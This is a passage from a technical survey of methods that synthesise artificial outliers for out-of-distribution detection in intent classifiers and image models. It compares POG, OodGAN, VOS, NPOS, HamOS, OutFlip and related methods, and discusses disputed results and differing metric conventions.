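OodGAN improved on training without outliers by about a third of a percentage point. Podolskiy and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.6 points between runs on this dataset for both their LSTM and their convolutional classifier, so OodGAN's gain could easily be chance. OodGAN beat the reimplemented POG mainly because the reimplementation did worse than training without outliers.

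Marek and colleagues blamed the autoencoder. They report its token accuracy, the share of words it reconstructed correctly, as 0.37%. If that is right, the autoencoder had learned almost nothing, because a decoder that ignored its input and always wrote the most common word would probably score higher. The figure may be a fraction with a percentage sign added by mistake, which would make the accuracy 37%. The autoencoder would still have been poor, since it would have reconstructed a five-word request completely only about once in 140 attempts if errors were independent.

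A broken autoencoder would disable POG, because the auxiliary classifier learns the intents from reconstructed requests and can't steer the generator if these are gibberish. It is less clear that training on gibberish outliers would make detection worse than training without outliers. Random word replacement also produces near-gibberish, yet it raised Zheng and colleagues' AUROC from 92.86% to 94.01%, so something else may also have gone wrong in the reimplementation.

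### Zheng and Chen's reply

Zheng and Chen replied that the underlying classifier was probably the main problem. The reimplemented version assigned supported requests to the right intent only 88.00% of the time, while a simple convolutional classifier exceeds 93% on CLINC150 and BERT reaches 97%. They argued that a classifier that separates the known intents well has usually learned better features, which also help it recognise outliers. The entropy penalty has little effect on accuracy, so it can't explain the low result.

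Weak classification does seem to be part of the explanation. Marek and colleagues' most accurate model reached only 90.11% accuracy on CLINC150, and their plain classifier's AUROC was two points below Zheng and colleagues'. The same pattern appears across networks. Podolskiy and colleagues measured an AUROC on CLINC150 of 90.9% for an LSTM, 94.1% for a convolutional network and 97.1% for RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, all trained without outliers.

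But a classifier's accuracy doesn't determine how well it detects outliers. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, the plain classifier had an accuracy of 92.61%. The one trained with random word replacement was less accurate, at 90.96%, but detected outliers better. A set of 150 yes-or-no classifiers, one per intent, also detected outliers better than the plain classifier, with an accuracy of 91.84% and an AUROC of 94.24%. An accuracy a few points below the usual level suggests that the training went badly, but it can't by itself explain a 6.6-point gap in AUROC.

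The 88.00% figure may also be unreliable. Marek and colleagues report the same accuracy, to two decimal places, for their version of POG on ROSTD. One dataset has 150 intents, while the other has 12 and twice as much training data, so identical results would be quite a coincidence. One of the two figures may be a copying error.

Zheng and Chen also argued that the auxiliary classifier should learn alongside the generator, which may otherwise ignore it. This is plausible because a policy gradient learns from differences between rewards. If a strong classifier recognises the intent of nearly every early sentence, all the entropy rewards are close to zero and the generator has little to learn from.

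That objection fits OodGAN well, since its auxiliary classifier was fixed. It explains POG's poor result only if Marek and colleagues also fixed the classifier in their version of POG, which Zheng and Chen don't establish. Zheng and Chen also question the generator's word embeddings, which were trained on Wikipedia rather than on the larger amount of text they recommended, but they don't establish that this applied to Marek and colleagues' version of POG either. They don't discuss the autoencoder's accuracy, which was Marek and colleagues' own explanation for the result.

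Their last argument was that OodGAN did worse than a method with no generator. A plain classifier in their experiments had an AUROC of 92.86%, against OodGAN's 91.24%, and they cited several other papers with similar baselines. This is a serious objection for someone choosing a detector, because the more elaborate system did worse. The comparison is less useful as a test of the generated sentences, because the two figures come from different classifiers. Comparing OodGAN with Marek and colleagues' own plain classifier is fairer, and there OodGAN's sentences made almost no difference.

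### Metrics with different positive classes

Zheng and Chen listed four metrics for the two versions of POG. The largest gap was in AUPR, which was 98.9% for the original and 58.22% for the reimplementation. Most of that gap comes from a difference in definition.

AUPR is roughly the average precision as the threshold moves past each positive example. If outliers are positive, precision is the share of flagged inputs that are outliers, and the AUROC limits how high AUPR can be. The original POG has an AUROC of 95.41%. The ranking with the highest AUPR at that AUROC places 95.41% of the outliers ahead of every supported request and the remaining 4.59% behind all of them. Precision is 100% for the first group and about 18%, the outliers' share of the test set, for the second, so the average is 96%. The reported AUPR of 98.9% is higher, which confirms that Zheng and colleagues counted supported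 requests as positive.

The reimplementation's AUPR of 58.22% must have been computed with outliers as positive, because if supported requests were positive, its AUROC of 88.79% would require an AUPR above 90%. Marek and colleagues' table also contains AUPR values of 97.99% and 97.79%, which are too high for that convention, so the table mixes the two conventions.

Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, happened to measure how much this matters. They evaluated one detector on ROSTD under both conventions, with the same scores each time:

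| Positive class | AUROC | AUPR | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported requests | 85.0 | 94.8 | 75.4 |
| Outliers | 85.0 | 58.6 | 38.0 |

Swapping the positive class moved AUPR by 36 points and halved FPR95, while the detector stayed the same.

The FPR95 figures are therefore suspect too. Podolskiy and colleagues note that Zheng and colleagues treat supported requests as positive for this metric, while Gangal and colleagues treat outliers as positive. Marek and colleagues took their baselines from both. The reimplemented POG's FPR95 of 36.49% seems more consistent with treating outliers as positive. On CLINC150, Podolskiy and colleagues report an AUROC of 90.9% for the LSTM, and an FPR95 of 31.2% with outliers as positive and 50.7% with supported requests as positive.

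This could also make OodGAN look closer to the original POG than it was. A 28% reduction from 36.49% gives an FPR95 of about 26%, close to the 25.0% that Zheng and colleagues reported, but the two numbers measure different errors if the conventions differ. OodGAN is four points behind on AUROC, which doesn't depend on which class is treated as positive.

### What the exchange settles

The reimplemented result is not a fair measure of POG, because both sides agree that the system that produced it wasn't working properly. They disagree only about which part failed. Without that result, there is no basis for claiming that OodGAN beat POG on CLINC150.

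The exchange doesn't settle which way of generating sentences is better. Settling it would require training the same classifier once on OodGAN's sentences and once on POG's, with the same tuning for both. Marek and colleagues told Zheng and Chen that they couldn't share their code, which was part of an internal codebase. Outsiders therefore can't find out why Marek and colleagues' version of POG failed, or generate OodGAN's sentences with the original program. Zheng and Chen did release code for POG and a set of sentences it generated for CLINC150. The released code is a rewrite, because the original program belonged to Samsung and they could no longer retrieve it.

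The reply also does not confirm that POG's sentences are as useful as Zheng and colleagues first reported. Podolskiy and colleagues built a convolutional classifier with the same design, tuned it for accuracy on the supported intents, and trained it without outliers. Its AUROC on CLINC150 was 94.1%, about halfway between the scores of Zheng and colleagues' plain classifier and POG. Its FPR95, with supported requests as positive, was 24.4%, compared with 39.7% for Zheng and colleagues' plain classifier and 25.0% for POG. Better training therefore improved the plain classifier's FPR95 as much as the generated outliers had. POG's sentences might also improve Podolskiy and colleagues' classifier, but neither group tested this.

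## Outliers sampled as feature vectors

A classifier's last hidden layer turns each input into a feature vector, a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands, from which the final layer computes the logits. These numbers vary continuously whether the input is a photograph or a sentence. Several groups have therefore generated artificial feature vectors directly and trained a detector to recognise them as outliers. This avoids the word-choice problem because no sentence has to be written. POG also used continuous codes, but it had to decode them into words before its classifiers could use them.

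### A GAN on sentence features

*Out-of-domain Detection Based on Generative Adversarial Network* (Ryu, Koo and colleagues, 2018) was an early attempt of this kind. Lang and colleagues list it among the methods that work in a continuous feature space. The generator produces vectors that imitate the features of supported requests, and the discriminator learns to reject them and then serves as the detector. When Zheng and colleagues ran this method on CLINC150, its AUROC was 52.22%, little better than guessing.

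The standard theory of GANs suggests one reason. The best possible discriminator gives a vector the probability r / (r + g) of being real, where r is the density of real vectors at that point and g is the density of generated ones. If r is 0.3 and g is 0.1, the probability is 75%. If the generator succeeds, the two densities match and the probability is 50% everywhere. Training barely constrains the discriminator where both densities are close to zero, which is where most outliers should be.

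### Mixing the features of two requests

A much simpler method needs no generator. Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Scope Intent Detection with Self-Supervision and Discriminative Training*, take two training requests with different intents, compute their features h_α and h_β with BERT, and mix them:

outlier = θ · h_β + (1 − θ) · h_α, with θ random between 0 and 1

Suppose each feature vector had only two numbers, with "turn on the torch" at (4, 1) and "set an alarm for seven" at (0, 3). If θ is the weight on the torch request, θ = 0.5 gives the mixture (2, 2), halfway between them, and θ = 0.25 gives (1, 2.5). With θ = 0.95, the mixture is (3.8, 1.1), almost the same as the torch request, although training still labels it an outlier.

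These mixtures are meant to be near outliers. For far outliers, Zhan and colleagues add about half a million sentences from question-answering data and from reviews of businesses and films. A typical training batch has 100 real requests, 100 of these open-domain sentences and 400 mixtures. They fine-tune BERT along with the classifier, which has a reject class.

They tested the method on CLINC150 by treating 25%, 50% or 75% of the intents as known. The test outliers were queries for the remaining intents plus all 1,200 out-of-scope queries. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with a rejected outlier counted as correct. The first row shows results for a classifier trained without outliers and combined with the local outlier factor, a standard method that flags points in unusually sparse neighbourhoods.

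| Outliers in training | 25% known | 50% known | 75% known |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, with local outlier factor | 76.5 | 82.5 | 86.3 |
| Open-domain sentences only | 37.6 | 48.6 | 69.6 |
| Mixtures only | 82.0 | 83.1 | 84.2 |
| Both | 88.4 | 88.3 | 88.1 |

Zhan and colleagues conclude that the mixtures matter much more than the open-domain sentences, which is true when each is used alone. Most of the test outliers are requests to a voice assistant, and a classifier doesn't learn to reject those from open-domain sentences such as film reviews.

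The mixtures alone are less effective than their scores suggest. With 25% of the intents known, about 80% of the test queries are outliers, so a program that rejected everything would score about 80%. With 75% known, the mixtures alone did worse than the local outlier factor, which uses no artificial outliers. The method clearly beats both baselines only when it combines the two kinds of artificial outliers.

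Mixtures and open-domain sentences may work well together because they can cover different areas of the feature space. A mixture lies on the straight line between the vectors of two real requests, so mixing can fill the gaps between classes but cannot produce a vector beyond the outermost requests. Open-domain sentences can lie in those outer areas. The choice of sentences had little effect on accuracy, which changed by about one point or less when Zhan and colleagues used banking queries or programming questions instead.

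More mixtures didn't always help. In a test on banking queries, accuracy fell markedly when the number per batch rose to 5,000, perhaps because some mixtures fall inside known classes. The banking data are a good test of near outliers, since the withheld intents are also about banking. With 75% of intents known, the F1 score for outliers rose only from 56.9% with the local outlier factor to 60.7% with this method. This score combines the share of outliers the classifier catches with the share of its rejections that are correct.

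### Sampling the edge of a Gaussian

For images, Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS*, sample each class's edge instead of the space between classes. Virtual outlier synthesis (VOS) assumes that the features of each class form a Gaussian cloud. During training it repeats these steps:

1. Compute the average feature vector of each class from its 1,000 most recent examples, and one covariance matrix, shared by all classes, that describes the shape of the clouds.
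2. Draw 10,000 random vectors from each class's Gaussian.
3. Keep the one with the lowest density as an outlier.
4. Pass the outlier through the final layer to get its logits, and train the network to tell it from real features.

The last step uses the energy of the logits, −log Σ exp(z_k). In the earlier example with four intents, the torch request had logits of 1, 6, 0 and 0, so its energy is −6.0. The Bluetooth request had 4, 3, 0 and 0, for an energy of −4.3. Familiar inputs should have lower energy. Unlike the softmax, the energy depends on the overall size of the logits. Adding 5 to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged but lowers the energy by 5. A small extra network turns the energy into the detection score, which is the probability that the input is familiar.

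The effect of choosing the most extreme of 10,000 vectors depends on the number of dimensions. In two dimensions, that vector lies about 4.3 standard deviations from the class average, while half of all vectors lie within 1.2. In 512 dimensions, a typical vector is already about 22.6 standard deviations away, because small deviations in 512 directions add up. The most extreme of 10,000 is at about 25.3, only 12% further out. If real features followed the assumed Gaussian, VOS would therefore place its outliers only slightly outside the shell where the real data lie.

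Du and colleagues mainly tested VOS on object detection, in which a network finds and labels the objects in a photograph. They trained on 20 kinds of object from the PASCAL VOC dataset and used other kinds from COCO as outliers. The table compares several sources of training outliers.

| Training outliers | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None, scored by energy | 83.7 |
| Real features with added noise | 68.0 |
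| GAN images | 83.7 |
| Random Gaussian vectors | 86.0 |
| VOS | 88.7 |
| Real photographs | 90.2 |

VOS came within 1.5 points of training on real outliers. The GAN, based on the method of Lee and colleagues, gave no improvement over the energy score. Surprisingly, training on vectors of pure noise produced nearly half of VOS's gain. So a sampled outlier can be useful without resembling the features of any object, and part of the gain may come from the extra training objective rather than from where the outliers lie. Adding noise to real features made results much worse, presumably because the resulting vectors were labelled as outliers but were still typical of the known objects.

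With VOS outliers, a reject class also had a higher (worse) FPR95 than the energy objective, 65.3% compared with 47.5%. On CIFAR-10, VOS lowered the average FPR95 relative to the energy score without outliers, from 33.0% to 24.9% with one network and from 27.4% to 22.5% with another.

### Replacing the Gaussian with nearest neighbours

Real features need not form Gaussian clouds. Tao, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis*, therefore measure density by distance to other training examples. Their method, NPOS, first scales all feature vectors to length 1 and then:

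1. finds each vector's distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, and selects the vectors with the largest distances as the boundary of the data;
2. adds Gaussian noise to each selected vector several times;
3. keeps the noisy copy that is furthest from its own k-th nearest neighbour in the training data.

Suppose the training features are the unscaled numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and 7, and k is 2. Their distances to the second-nearest neighbour are 2, 1, 1, 2 and 5. The largest belongs to 7, so it is the boundary point. If adding noise to 7 gives 6.2, 7.5 and 8.1, their distances to the second-nearest training feature are 3.2, 4.5 and 5.1, so NPOS keeps 8.1. NPOS should avoid the harm that indiscriminate noise caused in the VOS experiments, because it starts from isolated points and filters the results.

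*OVOR* (2024), which used NPOS in a classifier that learns new classes over time, notes that NPOS can produce vectors that lie among the training samples despite its filter. This can happen because the third step picks the best of a batch of candidates, even if all of them are bad.

Tao and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a model pretrained to match images with captions, on 100 classes from ImageNet. They also replaced the usual cross-entropy loss with one that pulls the features of each class towards a single point, the embedding of the class's name. The table shows the average FPR95 over four sets of outliers.

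| Source of outliers | Cross-entropy | Clustering loss |
|---|---|---|
| VOS | 19.2 | 15.1 |
| NPOS | 17.9 | 5.8 |

Most of NPOS's advantage over VOS appears only with the clustering loss. With cross-entropy, NPOS got the same result (17.9%) as a detector that used no artificial outliers and scored each image by its distance to the training features. Tight clusters probably make it easier to find the empty space around each class. The outliers still contribute, because detection became much worse when Tao and colleagues reduced the outliers' weight in training almost to zero.

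When all 1,000 ImageNet classes were used, the advantage of NPOS over VOS with the clustering loss nearly disappeared. Their AUROCs were 91.22% and 91.19%, although NPOS had a lower FPR95, at 37.9% compared with 41.3%. NPOS was better on plants, animals and textures and worse on both sets of scene photographs.

### From easy outliers to hard ones

Boundary-aware learning, by Pei, Zhang and colleagues, in *Out-of-distribution Detection with Boundary Aware Learning*, returns to a GAN on features but gives its discriminator more kinds of outlier. The classifier is already trained and stays fixed. The discriminator receives a feature vector together with a class label, and learns to accept real vectors with their correct labels and reject four kinds of counterexample:

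- Vectors drawn evenly from the box that contains the current batch of features. If the first feature ranges from 0 to 5 in the batch, the first number is drawn from that range, and so on. Most of these are easy to reject.
- Real vectors paired with the wrong label.
- Vectors from the generator, which imitates the features of a chosen class.
- Generated vectors moved a small step in the direction that lowers the discriminator's score. These become harder as the generator improves.

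The last kind raises or lowers each number in the vector by the same amount, ε. Suppose a generated vector is (2, 1), and the discriminator's score rises with the first number and falls with the second. With ε = 0.3, the new vector is (1.7, 1.3).

The detection score is the classifier's highest probability multiplied by the discriminator's output. If the classifier gives an image a 97% probability of showing a truck, but the discriminator gives the image's features only a 10% probability of belonging to a truck, the score is 9.7%.

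With a CIFAR-10 classifier and TinyImageNet as the outliers, FPR95 fell from 41.1% for the classifier alone to 17.9% with an ordinary GAN and 5.0% with the full method. This makes Ryu and colleagues' approach look somewhat more promising, but here the discriminator is also given the predicted class, and its output only adjusts a score that already worked fairly well. Pei and colleagues chose an important weight by trying five values on this pair of datasets, so the 5.0% is probably optimistic. On the seventeen other combinations of datasets and network, the full method improved FPR95 by 0.5 to 14 points over Generalized ODIN, a strong earlier detector.

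Pei and colleagues criticise VOS for assuming Gaussian features. They show that when a network's last layer has only two numbers, the features of handwritten digits form narrow streaks rather than round clouds. In their own comparison, however, the sampling method mattered mainly when there were few features. Drawing the easy outliers evenly instead of from a Gaussian's tail raised AUROC from 94.3% to 96.5% with two features, but with 512 features both versions scored 98.1%.

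### Walking away from the midpoints

Li and Zhang (2025) argue in *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the earlier samplers produce outliers with too little variety. In their plots, some VOS outliers appear inside the known classes, and NPOS outliers gather in a few places. Their method, HamOS, produces a chain of outliers, each reached by a short path from the one before. All vectors have length 1, so they lie on a sphere.

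1. For two neighbouring classes, start at the midpoint between their centres.
2. Score the position by its distance to the k-th nearest example of each class, averaged over the two classes.
3. Give the point a random push and let it travel along the sphere in small steps. The gradient of the score bends its path towards higher scores.
4. Usually accept the place where it stops, but refuse it if it lies much deeper inside any known class than the starting midpoint did.
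5. Keep each accepted position as an outlier, and repeat from there.

This way of moving is called Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and it treats the point like a ball rolling over a landscape. Suppose two tight classes are at (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The midpoint, (0.71, 0.71, 0), is 0.77 from each. The point (0, 0, 1) is 1.41 from both, so it has a higher score and the ball tends to roll toward it. A third class at that point wouldn't change the score, which involves only the first two classes. The refusal rule in step 4 covers every class, so it would block the move.

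The network trains on these outliers and also uses a clustering loss from CIDER, an earlier method that uses no outliers. This makes CIDER the most informative comparison. The table gives the average FPR95.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIDER, no outliers | 16.3 | 49.6 | 46.3 |
| VOS | 42.4 | 58.6 | 46.0 |
| NPOS | 14.4 | 51.4 | 50.4 |
| HamOS | 10.5 | 46.7 | 44.6 |

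HamOS improved on CIDER by 5.8 points on CIFAR-10 but only by 3.0 and 1.7 on the two larger sets of classes. NPOS, which also relies on tight clusters, was worse than CIDER on both larger sets. VOS was unstable on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 21 points between runs. Li and Zhang ran all the methods themselves, fine-tuning existing networks for 20 epochs, and other conditions might suit VOS and NPOS better. Still, much of the progress since VOS seems to come from how the network arranges the known classes, and less of it from the outliers.

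The printed loss for outliers in HamOS is the average of log p_k over all classes, which training is supposed to minimize. For two classes, this average is −0.69 for an even prediction and −2.31 for a prediction of 99% and 1%. Minimizing it would therefore make predictions on outliers more confident, the opposite of what the confidence loss does. The formula may be missing a minus sign, since the stated aim is to make outliers unlikely to belong to any class.

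### Decoding sampled vectors into images

A decoder can also turn a sampled vector into an image. The decoder is usually a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images. It makes a new image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at each step, guided by a vector that normally encodes a written description.

*Dream the Impossible* (2023) uses this guidance in a method called Dream-OOD. The method first trains an image encoder so that the features of truck images, for example, lie close to the vector for the word "truck". It then samples a vector from the sparse region around the truck features and gives it to the diffusion model in place of the word. The resulting image should look like something related to a truck but not quite one, and the classifier trains on it as it would on a real outlier.

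In *BOOD*, Liao, Yang and colleagues (2025) take the real features closest to the border between two classes, push them just across it, and decode the results. A truck vector pushed too far into the region for cars may decode into an ordinary car. On CIFAR-100, they report an average FPR95 of about 10.7%, 29.6 points lower than the previous best method. HamOS had 46.7% on the same dataset, but with a different set-up, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure how much decoding helps.

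Other methods from 2025 steer the diffusion model during generation instead of choosing a vector in advance. *GOOD* (2025) uses an existing classifier to push the developing image towards unlikely pixels and sparse regions of feature space, which avoids the instability of altering the guiding vector. *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) takes a real image and a text prompt, and repaints part of the image with a diffusion model. It then adjusts the noise over a few rounds, using the energy score of an ordinary classifier as the loss.

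Decoding is easier here than it was for POG, partly because a small decoding error usually leaves the object in an image recognisable but can change the crucial word in a sentence. These diffusion models had also already learned from large general collections of images, while POG's decoder learned to write from 15,000 short requests. Such models tend to turn even an unusual vector into a plausible picture, whereas POG's decoder often produced broken grammar.

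The diffusion model's prior training makes comparisons with VOS or HamOS uneven, because it adds knowledge of objects absent from the classifier's training data. As *GOOD* acknowledges, the outliers can only be as diverse as the images the diffusion model has learned to make. The decoder may also produce an image that isn't an outlier. If it turns a vector from the edge of the truck class into an ordinary truck, training on that image as an outlier teaches the classifier to reject trucks.

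### Vectors that no input can produce

Without a decoder, nobody can look at a sampled vector and judge whether it is a sensible outlier. Some vectors don't correspond to any possible input. Many image networks end in ReLU units, for example, so their features are never negative, but a Gaussian fitted to those features can easily produce negative numbers. If each of 512 numbers had a 2% chance of being negative, practically every sampled vector would contain at least one. A discriminator could recognise the vectors by that alone, and so do very well on the artificial outliers without learning anything about real ones.

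This problem affects some methods more than others. Mixtures of two non-negative vectors are non-negative, and so are vectors drawn from the box around a batch. VOS can produce negative numbers, but its extra network receives only the energy, a single value, so it can't use the individual features. NPOS trains a small network on the whole vector, but then discards that network and uses the highest class probability as the detection score, so its outliers can improve detection only by changing the features.

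That indirect route can work even with vectors that no input could produce. To separate real features from artificial ones, the encoder may pack the known classes more tightly, which leaves more empty space for the features of real outliers. Li and Zhang measured the angle between the features of CIFAR images and those of real outliers. The angle averaged 59° with CIDER, 71° with NPOS and 79° with HamOS. So training on sampled vectors moved real outliers away from the known classes, whether or not any input could produce those vectors.

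### Information missing from the features

More fundamentally, a detector that works on features can use only the information the encoder keeps. To separate the phone assistant's four intents, the encoder needs to recognise "torch", "alarm" and "music", and it could treat any other request beginning with "turn on" as a request for Wi-Fi. "Turn on the Wi-Fi please" and "turn on the Bluetooth please" might then have exactly the same features, in which case the detector would give both the same score, however carefully its training outliers were sampled.

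Boundary-aware learning can't fix this, because its encoder is frozen. The other methods keep training the encoder, but the sampled vectors enter the network after it. Training on these vectors can change how the encoder arranges the features of known requests, but it doesn't expose the encoder to the word "Bluetooth" or directly train it to distinguish that word from "Wi-Fi".

Some evidence suggests that training on known classes removes useful information. Lang and colleagues report that in experiments by Uppaal and colleagues (2023), pretrained language models detected far outliers better before fine-tuning on the known classes than after. In Pei and colleagues' tests, widening the last layer from 2 features to 1,024 raised AUROC from 96.5% to 98.8%, perhaps because a wider layer has room for details the classifier doesn't strictly need. But Du and colleagues found that VOS worked best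 on the last hidden layer. Earlier layers should retain more of the input, so retaining more information evidently isn't enough if the known classes aren't well separated.

Decoded outliers avoid part of this problem because they pass through the whole network. If a generated image and a real truck have the same features, their training losses conflict, and the encoder can resolve this by learning a detail that separates the two images. A written request for Bluetooth would let the phone assistant's encoder learn such a detail too, which is a reason to generate actual sentences even though choosing the words is difficult.

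## Outliers made by editing real sentences

Real requests already have natural wording, so several groups change only the words that determine a request's intent. Changing "torch" to "heating" in "turn on the torch please", for example, gives a fluent request that a phone can't carry out. In their survey, Lang and colleagues call this phrase distortion. It requires a way to choose the words and some assurance that the edited sentence has lost its original intent, but no GAN or decoder.

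### Ranking replacement words with a gradient

*OutFlip* (Choi, Shin and colleagues, 2021) adapted *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), a method of attacking text classifiers by finding tiny changes to a text that make the classifier give the wrong answer. In one *HotFlip* example, changing the last letter of "mood" to a capital P in a news item changed the prediction from "World" at 57% to "Sci/Tech" at 95%.

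HotFlip starts with the gradient g of the classifier's loss with respect to the embedding of one word. It uses that gradient to score possible replacements. If the current word has the embedding e_a and a candidate has e_b, the first-order estimate is:

change in loss ≈ g · (e_b − e_a)

Suppose embeddings have two numbers, "torch" is at (2, 1), and g is (−0.3, 0.1) for a request with the torch intent. If "heating" is at (1, −2), the estimated change from replacing "torch" with "heating" is −0.3 × (1 − 2) + 0.1 × (−2 − 1) = 0. The table compares "heating" with two other candidates.

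| Replacement | Embedding | Cosine similarity to "torch" | Estimated change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| flashlight | (2.2, 0.9) | 0.997 | −0.07 |
| heating | (1, −2) | 0 | 0 |
| Wi-Fi | (−1, 1) | −0.32 | +0.90 |

A single backward pass through the classifier gives g, and the formula then scores the whole vocabulary without running the classifier again. There is no generator to train, so it doesn't matter that gradients can't pass through a choice of words. The scores are rough estimates, because the loss doesn't change linearly between two words whose embeddings may be far apart.

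An attacker wants to raise the classifier's loss without changing the sentence's meaning. Ebrahimi and colleagues noted that swapping "good" for "bad" changes the correct answer too, so they allowed only replacements with a similarity above 0.8 to the original word and the same part of speech. With these and similar limits, they could make only 41 adversarial examples from a test set of film reviews. Choi and colleagues reversed both conditions and looked for dissimilar words that hardly raise the loss, so that the meaning changes but the classifier still predicts the old intent. In the table, "flashlight" is too similar to the original word and "Wi-Fi" raises the loss too much, so "heating" is chosen.

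The full OutFlip procedure is:

1. Mask each word of a request in turn, and find the one whose absence lowers the correct intent's logit most.
2. Skip the request unless that word is one of the five most frequent such words for its intent.
3. Rank the vocabulary by estimated change in loss, keep the lowest 1%, and discard words whose similarity to the original exceeds a limit, usually 0.3.
4. Swap in one of the remaining words at random.
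5. Keep the new sentence as an outlier if the classifier still predicts the old intent.

Choi and colleagues then retrained the classifier with a reject class for these outliers and repeated the process, usually for three rounds. They dropped the part-of-speech rule because they did not need fluent outliers. The new word may therefore not fit grammatically, although most of each sentence keeps its original wording.

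### What OutFlip improved

Choi and colleagues withheld some intents from training and used them as the test outliers. They used SNIPS (seven voice-assistant intents), ATIS (18 kinds of flight enquiry) and a Korean dataset from the company Kakao (48 intents). The table shows F1 scores for convolutional classifiers, in per cent and averaged over classes. The second row shows results for a classifier trained to keep the intents far apart, combined with the local outlier factor.

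| Detector | SNIPS, 25% known | SNIPS, 75% | ATIS, 25% | ATIS, 75% | Kakao, 25% | Kakao, 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability, threshold 50% | 34.2 | 73.1 | 64.6 | 62.0 | 66.2 | 89.6 |
| Wide margins, local outlier factor | 61.5 | 88.3 | 71.7 | 68.7 | 80.3 | 90.6 |
| OutFlip | 79.2 | 89.0 | 74.2 | 69.4 | 81.8 | 86.9 |

OutFlip's 45-point gain over the first row on SNIPS is misleading. When only a quarter of the seven intents are known, the classifier has one or two classes, so its highest probability is never below 50% and the first row's detector can't reject anything. Compared with the second row, OutFlip gained 18 points on SNIPS when few intents were known, but less than a point on SNIPS and ATIS when 75% were known.

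On the Korean data with 75% of classes known, OutFlip did worse than both alternatives. Choi and colleagues blamed the Korean word embeddings, which solved only 51% of a set of word analogies, compared with 83% for the English ones. Their explanation is plausible because OutFlip depends on embeddings to exclude synonyms.

The edited sentences also helped classifiers other than the one used to make them. Choi and colleagues added them to BERT's training data and tested it with 75% of intents known. BERT's score on SNIPS rose from 70.5% to 86.9%. Its score on ATIS stayed at about 72.5%, although a larger version of BERT improved there.

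### Replacing phrases

ODIST (Shu, Benajiba and colleagues, 2021) replaces phrases in real requests and filters the results with a pretrained language model. *Estimating Soft Labels for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection* (Lang, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) gives examples of ODIST's output. In one, a question about the programming framework Spring became "Creating Your Own Home in Spring", which is fluent and clearly no longer about programming.

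ODIST also draws a boundary around each known intent in feature space and rejects anything outside all of them, so the closest comparison is an earlier detector that uses such boundaries without outliers. On CLINC150, ODIST raised accuracy from 87.6% to 89.8% with 25% of intents known and from 86.3% to 87.7% with 75% known. On banking queries, the gains were 2.8 and 1.7 points.

### Masking the words that reveal the class

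*Pseudo Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection using Pretrained Transformers* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2023) removes class-related words instead of looking for replacements. A transformer's attention score for each word determines how much that word contributes to the summary vector that the classifier uses. The method masks words from the highest score down until the sentence's features are further from every class than those of any training example. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much features normally vary in each direction.

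Suppose no training request has a squared distance above 20. Masking "torch" in "turn on the torch please" gives a squared distance of 14, so the method also masks "on". This raises the distance to 23, which is above the limit, so the method stops. During training, random vocabulary words fill the gaps, so the classifier might see "turn river the cheese please". This preserves sentence length and some wording, but not grammar. The random words raised AUROC from 96.3% to 97.5% on a version of CLINC150 with half the training data.

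Training treats the masked sentences as an additional class and uses a contrastive loss, which pulls features of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. The table gives AUROC for RoBERTa classifiers, all using Mahalanobis distance as the outlier score.

| Known data | Test outliers | Ordinary training | Contrastive loss, no outliers | Contrastive loss, masked sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
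| CLINC150 | Its out-of-scope queries | 97.55 | 97.63 | 97.66 |
| CLINC150, half the training data | The same | 96.81 | 97.38 | 97.48 |
| News, five topics | 36 other topics | 79.77 | 80.19 | 81.77 |
| Film reviews (SST2) | Business reviews | 64.64 | 90.16 | 92.76 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | Reviews edited to reverse the opinion | 60.48 | 60.46 | 61.15 |

Most of the large gain on SST2 comes from the contrastive loss. The masked sentences then reduced FPR95 (here, the share of outliers accepted) from 60.2% to 36.8%. The outliers in this test are business reviews, which are also positive or negative, so the detector was recognising a change of domain, not a new class. On CLINC150, where the outliers have unsupported intents, the masked sentences made almost no difference to AUROC.

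Kim and colleagues found that masked sentences were closer to the CLINC150 classes than film reviews or news were. They did not report how far CLINC150's own outliers were from the classes, so the comparison doesn't show that masked sentences resemble those outliers. They also found that masking more words than necessary made detection worse, which supports keeping artificial outliers near the data.

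### When the edit keeps the intent

All these methods can change a sentence's words without changing its intent. For example, a method may replace "torch" with "flashlight" and label the result an outlier.

OutFlip's last check can't catch this mistake. It keeps a sentence if the classifier still predicts the torch intent, which happens both when the classifier is wrong about a real outlier and when it is right about a synonym such as "flashlight". OutFlip therefore relies on the similarity limit to reject synonyms, and that limit only works if the embeddings place them close together. A language-model filter that favours natural sentences wouldn't help either, because "flashlight" sounds natural in the sentence.

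The damage depends on the other training data. If six of ten equivalent requests have the torch label and four have the outlier label, predicting 60% torch and 40% outlier minimises cross-entropy. If "flashlight" appears in the outliers but in no real training request, the detector may learn to reject an ordinary way of asking for the torch.

Choi and colleagues checked 200 of OutFlip's outliers for ATIS by hand and found 14 errors, or 7%. Twelve occurred because OutFlip had changed the wrong word. "Denver" appears in 797 of 4,334 flight requests, so OutFlip can wrongly select it as a word that defines the intent, even though the sentence is still a flight request after the city is replaced. In another error, changing "fare" to "airplane" in a question about the cheapest round trip turned it into a request for flights, which is another known intent, but the classifier still predicted the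 fare intent and OutFlip kept the sentence.

The rate was much higher in the study by Lang and colleagues, who generated 1,000 outliers by ODIST's method and asked crowd workers to annotate them. Up to 39% still had a known intent. For example, "how do you say please in arabic" became the same question about Spanish, which is still a translation request, and a request to transfer $500 between accounts became one to transfer $50. A language model can easily suggest another language or amount, but such details often don't affect the intent.

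The 7% and 39% figures show that the problem is too common to ignore. They come from different methods and annotators, so they don't establish that OutFlip is more than five times as accurate.

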